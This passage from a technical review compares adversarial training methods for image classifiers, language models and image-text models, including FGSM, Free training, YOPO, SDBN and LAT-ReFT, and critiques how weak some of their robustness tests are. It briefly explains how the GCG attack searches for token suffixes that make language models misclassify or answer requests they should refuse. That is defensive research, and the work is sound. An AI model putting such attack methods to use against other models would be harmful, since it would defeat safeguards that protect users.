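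The comparison with training from scratch has another weakness, because the fine-tuned model is a Swin transformer and the model trained from scratch is a ResNet-50. Zhao and Bagchi used the ResNet because a transformer learned too slowly from scratch, reaching about 26% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 40 epochs. *SORA* (2026), which proposes another fast training method, found that small ViTs were less prone to catastrophic overfitting than ResNets. Some of the stability that Zhao and Bagchi credit to robust pretraining could come from the architecture. This doesn't affect their comparison of the four fine-tuning methods, which all used the same Swin.

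### Accuracy and time at the usual budgets

At ε = 8, switching from PGD-7 to FGSM lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.39 points on Swin and 1.85 on ViT across five datasets, and raised natural accuracy by 1.21 and 1.27 points. At ε = 4, robust accuracy fell by 0.39 points on Swin, the only model tested at that setting. The next table shows the loss of robust accuracy at ε = 8 for each method, in percentage points.

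| Method | Swin-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.95 | 1.66 |
| BitFit | 1.37 | 1.80 |
| Linear probing | 1.46 | 2.04 |
| Adapters | 1.78 | 1.90 |

Full fine-tuning lost the least on both networks. The differences are small and come from single runs, but they provide no evidence that parameter-efficient methods make FGSM more effective at ε = 8. The extra stability of these methods has no effect at this budget because full fine-tuning is also stable.

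These models also resist AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD-10. On 1,000 test images, the average gap between PGD and FGSM training at ε = 4 was 0.1 points on Dogs and 0.5 on Flowers. At ε = 8, it was 0.5 on Dogs and 0.4 on Flowers. The largest single loss was 2.7 points, for BitFit on Flowers at ε = 8. Zhao and Bagchi did not run AutoAttack at larger budgets, so the evidence for stability at ε = 12 and above comes only from PGD-10.

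Switching from PGD-7 to FGSM saves far more time than freezing parameters does with PGD-7. On Caltech256, the average time over the four methods fell from 776 to 192 minutes with Swin and from 670 to 166 with ViT. Adapters with FGSM took a quarter as long as full fine-tuning with PGD-7 and had higher average robust accuracy on Swin (46.3% against 43.9%). Most of that lead comes from Dogs, where full fine-tuning does badly. On the other four datasets, adapters average 49.1% and full fine-tuning 48.7%.

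Neither a random start nor GradAlign, both remedies for catastrophic overfitting, improved robustness. On Caltech256 at ε = 8, robust accuracy averaged 53.68% with plain FGSM, 53.28% with a random start and 53.68% with GradAlign, which took 51% longer. One would expect this if there was no catastrophic overfitting to prevent.

However, the GradAlign timings raise a doubt about that comparison. The penalty added 97 to 100 minutes to every method, almost exactly the time of one extra attack step. That is enough time to compute a second input gradient, but not for double backpropagation, which made training three times as slow in the original experiments. The penalty may never have influenced the parameters in these runs. If so, they don't show what GradAlign would do in fine-tuning.

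### Single-step training in both stages of RoLI

FGSM saves the most time with Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI) because RoLI needs two rounds of adversarial training, one for the head and then one for the main fine-tuning. Zhao and Bagchi tried all four combinations of attacks on Dogs, using full fine-tuning in the second round. The table gives the total time at ε = 4 and the robust accuracy under PGD-10.

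| Attack for the head | Attack for full fine-tuning | Minutes | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | PGD-7 | 749.0 | 64.64% | 36.56% |
| PGD-7 | FGSM | 465.1 | 64.63% | 35.47% |
| FGSM | PGD-7 | 465.3 | 65.73% | 37.35% |
| FGSM | FGSM | 181.8 | 64.56% | 35.34% |

At ε = 4, using FGSM in both rounds saved more than nine hours and lowered robust accuracy by 0.08 points. At ε = 8, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.22 points. Training the head with FGSM and the whole network with PGD gave the highest robust accuracy at both values of ε, so a weaker attack is evidently good enough for training the head.

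But at ε = 4, the second round took extra time and lowered robust accuracy. Linear probing with FGSM alone reached 68.99% robust accuracy on Dogs in 68.7 minutes, 4.4 points more than RoLI with FGSM in both rounds. AutoAttack lowered the linearly probed model's accuracy to 54.3%, so its lead might shrink under that attack, but Zhao and Bagchi report no AutoAttack results for RoLI. At ε = 8, the second round raised robust accuracy from 33.37% to 35.34%.

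### Single-step attacks from standard models

Zhao and Bagchi started every fine-tuning run from a robust model. The main experiments with parameter-efficient methods on standard models, including those of Hua and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues, used multi-step attacks.

One exception is TORA-ViTs, the two-adapter design that Li and Xu trained with FGSM. It was robust to PGD-5, so the training did not collapse, but the budget was only ε = 1. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM worked on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to ε = 6, even when training from scratch.

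*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) varies the number of attack steps while training LoRA modules in CLIP, which had no adversarial pretraining. In one setting, training with a single step raised accuracy under FGSM from 21.70% to 34.83%, but accuracy under a second, apparently multi-step, attack rose only from 16.11% to 16.92%. Training with ten steps raised accuracy under the second attack to 34.16%. In another setting, a single step raised accuracy under that attack from 11.74% to 27.58%. These results suggest that a single step can be too weak when the starting model is not robust. Neither single-step result looks like catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under FGSM would jump while accuracy under PGD fell towards zero.

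There is also a theoretical reason to expect FGSM to work less well on standard models. FGSM training from scratch starts well because a randomly initialised network has high gradient alignment, 0.85 in the ResNet-18. Adversarial pretraining also tends to keep the loss close to linear around each image, but ordinary pretraining does not encourage this, so FGSM may be inaccurate from the first batch. The choice of attack hardly matters for linear probing, since even PGD-7 could not make a head on standard features robust. Finding out whether FGSM works for LoRA and adapters at ε = 8 would take a direct comparison with PGD.

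### Free adversarial training and YOPO

Two other methods reduce the cost of the attack by sharing work between the attack and the parameter update. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced, gets both gradients from the same backward pass:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the perturbed batch to obtain the weight gradient and the input gradient.
2. Update the parameters with the weight gradient and the perturbation with the input gradient.
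3. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the number of updates the same as in ordinary training. With m = 8 on CIFAR-10, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7 training. Accuracy under the PGD-20 attack was 46.82%, slightly above the 45.84% for PGD-7 training.

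Freezing weights reduces computation by a larger fraction in Free training than in PGD training. If each pass counts as one unit of work, a Free training update takes 3 units with full fine-tuning and about 2 with BitFit, adapters or LoRA. This is a reduction of a third, compared with 6% for PGD-7. Linear probing also takes 2 units, twice as many as in ordinary training, so the attack adds computation for this method but not for the others.

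FGSM may still need less compute than Free training. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion needed 96 epochs of Free training to get results comparable to other methods after 30. At 3 units per update for Free training and 5 for FGSM, that is 288 units per image against 150. Parameter-efficient methods reduce these to 2 and 4 units per update, so the same numbers of epochs would take 192 units against 120. Free training can also overfit catastrophically at larger perturbation budgets. Zhao and Bagchi did not test it in fine-tuning.

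YOPO, from *You Only Propagate Once* (2019), exploits the fact that the perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. A full forward and backward pass gives q, the derivative of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. YOPO then holds q fixed and updates the perturbation several times using only the first layer:

δ ← P( δ + α · sign(J₀(x + δ)ᵀ q) )

J₀ holds the derivatives of the first layer's output with respect to the pixels. YOPO-3-5 makes three full passes and follows each with five of these low-compute updates. On CIFAR-10 it reached 87.27% natural accuracy and 43.04% under PGD-20 in 299 minutes. Shafahi and colleagues found Free training (48.03%) and the slower YOPO-5-3 (47.98%) about equally robust on the same type of network. According to *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), single-step methods later proved more effective than both.

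YOPO also collects its weight gradients during the full passes, so freezing most weights would again save about a third of the work. But YOPO may not suit a ViT, because a ViT's first layer, which turns patches into vectors, is linear. J₀ is therefore constant, and all five first-layer updates move the perturbation in the same direction. With a step size of 2 and ε = 8, they amount to one large step that stops at the ε limit. Treating the patch layer and the first transformer block together as the "first layer" would let the direction change between updates, and each update would take roughly a twelfth of the compute of a full pass.

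## Do the same results hold for language models and for models of images and text?

Adversarial training with parameter-efficient methods also makes language models more resistant to attack, but the comparison with full fine-tuning is less clear than for image classifiers. In the most detailed comparison, full fine-tuning was ahead on one text task and behind on two others. Memory savings can be much larger than in the image experiments, depending on where the trained parameters are in the network. For models of images and text, the available experiments mostly compare LoRA with other parameter-efficient methods, and some of their tests probably overstate robustness.

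### Attacks on text

An attacker can raise a pixel value by 8/255, but text consists of tokens from a fixed list, and no token is a tiny distance from "card". PGD therefore can't change the text itself. A language model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and its blocks turn the embeddings into further vectors, called hidden activations. Both kinds of vector are continuous, so adversarial training can perturb them along the gradient. The perturbed vectors usually match no real text, so a model that resists them may still fail when someone changes the wording.

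Researchers therefore test the trained models on real text. Some add random typos or swap words and measure accuracy, which shows robustness to noise but not to a deliberate attack. Others search for the most harmful change and report the attack success rate. For a classifier, this is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. For a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests, it is the share of those requests that the attack makes the chatbot answer. Neither measure can be compared with robust accuracy at a pixel budget.

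Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common search method, appends a string of tokens to the text. In each round, it uses the gradient with respect to the embeddings to shortlist replacement tokens, tries some of them, and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

### Training with little data

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, perturb the embeddings with a single FGSM step of size ε = 0.0001.

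After three epochs of ordinary training, their method, SDBN, updates the trainable parameters using only the perturbed embeddings. They tested it with adapters, BitFit, LoRA and QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in fewer bits.

The table shows BERT's accuracy (%) without / with SDBN on unaltered questions from Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions. Each figure is an average over five runs.

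| Training data used | Adapters | BitFit | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.82 / 93.29 | 90.67 / 90.66 | 91.56 / 91.77 |
| 20% | 86.18 / 87.20 | 79.59 / 81.61 | 82.47 / 84.81 |
| 10% | 78.26 / 80.48 | 67.45 / 70.08 | 66.42 / 72.86 |
| 5% | 58.69 / 63.70 | 44.30 / 48.21 | 36.29 / 43.30 |

SDBN makes little difference with all the data but adds four to seven points with 5% of it (about 500 questions). In most image results, adversarial training lowers natural accuracy, though Tsipras and colleagues also saw it raise accuracy when training images were scarce. Some of SDBN's gain could come from faster learning. With 500 questions in batches of 32, even 23 epochs give fewer than 400 updates, and LoRA's score of 36% suggests it had not finished learning.

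The gain also depends heavily on ε. With 1,000 questions, ordinary LoRA reached 66.42%. LoRA with a perturbation of ε = 0.0001 reached 72.86%, but a perturbation ten times larger gave 63.03% and one ten times smaller gave 67.43%. The 72.86% appears in both the search for ε and the main results, so Cohen and colleagues may have chosen ε on the test data, which would somewhat inflate the gain.

Cohen and colleagues also compared the gains with those of full fine-tuning, on another language model, DeBERTa-v3, with a small part of Banking77. Averaged over unaltered questions and three kinds of word changes, SDBN added 19.6 points for LoRA, 12.8 for BitFit, 9.7 for adapters and only 0.9 for full fine-tuning. They suggest that the adversarial signal is more focused when few parameters can change. For this comparison, they report only the gains, not the final accuracies. A method that starts with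 low accuracy has more room to improve, so the figures don't show that LoRA with SDBN is better than full fine-tuning.

Small perturbations of embeddings are a poor model of typos. Deleting the "a" in "card" makes the model read two rare tokens, "c" and "rd", whose embeddings are far from the original one. A variant called SDBN-h therefore generates all versions x′ of a text x with one typo of a given type and picks the one with the largest value of

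⟨∇ₑL, E(x′) − E(x)⟩

where E gives the embeddings and ∇ₑL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings of x. This estimates how much each typo would raise the loss, so a single gradient is enough to rank them all. On a task about relations between words, LoRA's accuracy with one deleted letter was 60.67% with ordinary training, 60.84% with SDBN and 65.14% with SDBN-h.

To train models that write answers, Cohen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 produce altered versions of each training text and trained on the one with the highest loss. With 200 training examples, this raised the share of questions that Qwen-2.5-7B with LoRA answered exactly right from 58.00% to 72.84% on a reading test, and from 47.44% to 69.04% when the test contained typing errors. Training on a randomly chosen version instead would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the highest-loss version and how much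 from the extra text.

SDBN made each training step take 1.27 to 1.40 times as long and raised peak memory from 68.60 to 68.70 GiB. An extra forward and backward pass should double the time of a parameter-efficient step, so work other than these passes probably took up much of each step.

### LAT-ReFT

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) used latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs hidden activations instead of embeddings. They turned three language models into classifiers by adding a two-class head and fine-tuning them on ordinary text. They then ran adversarial training with eight PGD steps per batch, using both the original and the perturbed activations in the loss.

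Their parameter-efficient version, LAT-ReFT, freezes the model and trains an intervention after one block in the early or middle part of the network:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The 64 rows of the matrix R are orthogonal unit vectors, so Rh gives the components of the activation h in 64 directions. The intervention replaces these components with Wh + b and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Like LoRA, it can change only a few directions, but it changes activations at one point in the network, while LoRA changes weights throughout. The number of parameters it trains is 0.02% of the total in Pythia-1.4B and a smaller share in the larger models.

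The intervention has to act on many tokens, although the classifier reads only the last one. Suppose it repairs the last token's activation perfectly but leaves perturbations Δₜ on earlier tokens. In the next block, attention still brings in

Σₜ αₜ W_V Δₜ

where αₜ is the attention that the last token pays to token t and W_V is the value matrix. With Pythia on IMDB film reviews, widening the intervention from one token to the last 20 reduced the success rate of GCG from 61% to 26%.

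The next table compares GCG success rates (%) on IMDB, where lower is better. LAT uses full fine-tuning. CAT, an earlier method, trains LoRA modules and perturbs embeddings.

| Model | No defence | LAT | CAT with LoRA | LAT-ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99 | 10 | 35 | 26 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97 | 14 | 19 | 33 |

Full fine-tuning is the most robust method for every model here, but LAT-ReFT did better with Pythia on two other tasks. In a spam test, GCG succeeded on 8% of emails against LAT-ReFT and 29% against LAT. In a password test, it succeeded on 52% of texts against LAT-ReFT and 88% against LAT. He and colleagues attacked only 100 texts per test, so a rate near 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The attack was also short, with ten added tokens and ten rounds of search. A longer search could only raise the success rates, and might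 change the ranking of the methods.

R2D2, which trains on real GCG text, gave better protection on the password test, where the attack succeeded on only 4% of texts. But it required 5 to 22 times as much computation as LAT in the IMDB experiments. Attacking activations therefore saves a lot of computation by itself, even with full fine-tuning.

### What made the attack in LAT-ReFT faster

LAT-ReFT looks like an exception to the finding that training fewer parameters doesn't shorten the attack. For Pythia, it reduced computation by 31.5%, partly in the attack. The table breaks down the computation for a 512-token text, in trillions of arithmetic operations, using the formulas from He and colleagues.

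| Part | LAT | LAT-ReFT without pruning | LAT-ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 19.2 | 19.2 | 15.7 |
| Update | 9.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Total | 28.6 | 23.1 | 19.6 |

Freezing the model does not reduce the attack's 19.2 trillion operations. The attack becomes 18% shorter only because He and colleagues run it on a surrogate, a copy of the model without 25% of the neurons in its MLPs. They then apply the resulting perturbation to the full model. Full fine-tuning could also use a surrogate, but it would have to keep copying the changing weights to the surrogate and perhaps choose the neurons again during training.

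The choice of neurons greatly affects robustness. He and colleagues keep those with the largest product of activation and gradient, summed over a small set of ordinary training texts. With Pythia trained this way on IMDB, GCG succeeded on 33% of texts, compared with 26% when the full model was used to generate the training perturbations. Removing a random 25% of the neurons raised the success rate to 95%, and removing 50% by the activation-gradient rule raised it to 89%. In both cases, the surrogate's perturbations were evidently too weak against the full model to make it much more robust.

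Most of the total saving comes from the update, which takes 5.5 trillion fewer operations with LAT-ReFT. About half of that reduction comes from not computing gradients for the frozen weights. Stopping the backward pass at the intervention saves another 1.4 trillion, and the remaining 1.3 trillion come from omitting an extra forward pass that the LAT program runs. The update matters more here than in PGD-7 training on images because it processes both the original and the perturbed text.

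The other two models need separate explanations. For Qwen, LAT attacks layer 8 and LAT-ReFT attacks layer 18, so each backward pass of LAT-ReFT's attack is shorter even without pruning. For Llama, the published total of 139.8 trillion operations is almost exactly what the formulas give without pruning, so the 16% saving apparently comes entirely from the update. The 29.6% average saving that He and colleagues report therefore combines savings with different causes.

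When an attack perturbs activations rather than pixels, the layers before the perturbation produce the same activations in all eight attack steps, so a program could compute them once per batch. The formulas count a complete forward pass for every step. Reusing these activations would save about 2 trillion operations for Pythia, with either full fine-tuning or LAT-ReFT.

### Time and memory with language models

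He and colleagues also measured time and peak memory on an H200 graphics card, with eight attack steps for each method.

| Method | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| LAT, full fine-tuning | 0.6517 s, 25.39 GB | 0.6469 s, 56.44 GB |
| CAT with LoRA | 0.7908 s, 25.29 GB | 0.8613 s, 51.18 GB |
| LAT-ReFT | 0.4442 s, 11.01 GB | 0.5650 s, 14.77 GB |

The LoRA results resemble those for images. LoRA saved less than 1% of the memory with Pythia and 9% with Qwen. Each step took 21% to 33% longer than with full fine-tuning, although the formulas predict slightly less work. CAT and LAT also perturb different parts of the network, so LoRA may not be the only cause of the difference.

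LAT-ReFT saved 57% of the memory with Pythia and 74% with Qwen. LoRA trains less than 1% of each model, so the number of trained parameters can't explain why LAT-ReFT saved so much more. Because LoRA has modules throughout the network, its update must keep activations from all 24 blocks of Pythia for both the original and the perturbed text, while LAT-ReFT needs them only from the 11 blocks after the intervention. He and colleagues report only total memory, but this difference probably accounts for much of the saving.

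The time saving was 32% with Pythia, close to the prediction, but only 13% with Qwen, where the formulas predict 41%. He and colleagues attribute the difference to fixed overhead, such as the time taken to start each operation on the graphics processor.

All these models are classifiers. He and colleagues expect the savings in computation to carry over to models that write text, but they leave it to future work to test robustness against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules.

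### LoRA without adversarial training

Some evidence suggests that LoRA leaves language models more robust than full fine-tuning to both noisy text and deliberate attacks, even when training uses only ordinary text. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2025 master's thesis by Ajinkya More for this claim, but their own results show that any such advantage has limits. When they trained models on fewer than 1,000 questions from Banking77 using LoRA, BitFit or adapters, the models all became much less accurate on questions with swapped words, and some lost more than half their accuracy.

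In the image experiments by Li and colleagues, which used very small perturbations, LoRA had a similar but inconsistent advantage. Testing LoRA and full fine-tuning with GCG on the same language model would be more informative, since GCG succeeded on at least 96% of IMDB reviews and spam-test emails against the fully fine-tuned models that had no defence.

### AdvCLIP-LoRA

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest match. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* introduces AdvCLIP-LoRA, which adds LoRA to all the weight matrices in CLIP's image and text encoders. The attack changes only the images, so it can use the usual pixel perturbations.

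The table shows natural accuracy, accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD, in that order, for CLIP with a ViT-B/16. The figures are unweighted averages, in percent, over eight datasets, including ImageNet and datasets of textures, food, pets and flowers.

| Training | One image per class | Four images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 78.1 / 20.6 / 8.3 | 81.2 / 20.5 / 8.9 |
| AdvCLIP-LoRA, one attack step | 70.9 / 31.6 / 13.3 | 79.3 / 45.4 / 35.5 |
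| AdvCLIP-LoRA, ten attack steps | 55.9 / 44.4 / 23.6 | 78.9 / 64.3 / 65.3 |

With four images per class, ten attack steps raised accuracy under PGD by 56 points and lowered natural accuracy by only 2.3. With one image per class, accuracy under PGD rose by 15 points and natural accuracy fell by 22.

However, the tests under attack are hard to interpret. PGD is normally a stronger attack than FGSM, yet the best model was slightly more accurate under PGD. On the food dataset with 16 images per class, training with six attack steps instead of four raised accuracy under FGSM from 32.68% to 66.18%, but accuracy under PGD only from 48.56% to 55.57%. Similar jumps appear between the same two settings on several datasets, so the FGSM test may have changed between runs. Testing with AutoAttack at one fixed budget would show how robust these models are.

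The paper also proves that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient of its worst-case loss is nearly zero. In the formula behind this proof, the maximum is outside the average:

min over A, B of [ max over δ of E[ L(W₀ + BA, x + δ, y) ] ]

A single perturbation δ therefore has to work for all images, which makes the attack weaker than in the objective of Mądry and colleagues, where the attacker can choose a new δ for each image. The proof also assumes that the loss has a single peak as a function of δ, but Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks in real networks. The proof therefore gives little assurance about ordinary PGD attacks.

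AdvCLIP-LoRA had higher natural accuracy than five adversarial versions of prompt tuning. The comparison used 16 images per class. The results for prompt tuning came from an earlier paper, so differences in training and testing could contribute to the gap.

### LoRA in the projection heads of multimodal encoders

Some encoders place images, sound, video and other kinds of data in one shared feature space. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, kept such an encoder frozen and trained a small network, called a projection head, on its features. They first trained the head to reproduce the features of ordinary inputs. They then trained it on adversarial examples with ε = 8, updating either all its weights or rank-8 LoRA modules. According to Liao and colleagues, AdvLoRA, an earlier method for models of images and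 text, puts LoRA modules in several transformer layers.

The next table gives three accuracies for the UniBind encoder, in percent and separated by slashes: natural accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 2, and accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8. Both heads were trained with a cross-entropy loss.

| Data | No adversarial training | Full head | Head with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 82.9 / 4.0 / 0.3 | 63.8 / 9.3 / 4.7 | 60.5 / 7.5 / 4.1 |
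| 3D point clouds | 71.8 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 53.4 / 61.5 | 19.4 / 39.0 / 46.9 |
| Thermal images | 72.9 / 8.9 / 0.2 | 74.5 / 93.0 / 98.6 | 68.8 / 92.2 / 98.8 |
| Sounds | 70.6 / 7.7 / 1.5 | 40.1 / 35.4 / 48.3 | 70.5 / 8.5 / 2.3 |

Several of these figures can't be true robust accuracies, because they are higher than the natural accuracy. For example, the full head classified 74.5% of unaltered thermal images correctly and 98.6% of those attacked at ε = 8. Robust accuracy also can't rise with the perturbation budget, since ε = 8 allows every perturbation that ε = 2 allows.

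This probably happened because the attack targeted the frozen encoder without the new head. The thermal dataset has only two classes, so a head could learn to recognise the perturbation and reverse the encoder's answer. An attack on the encoder and head together would probably find very different perturbations. Eskandar and colleagues found the same kind of error in prompt tuning.

Although this test appears weak, neither head reached 5% accuracy on ImageNet photographs at ε = 8. Training with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of ordinary and adversarial examples of the same class, kept natural accuracy at 82.75%, but accuracy under attack was only 5.25%. These results agree with the failure of linear probing on standard image classifiers.
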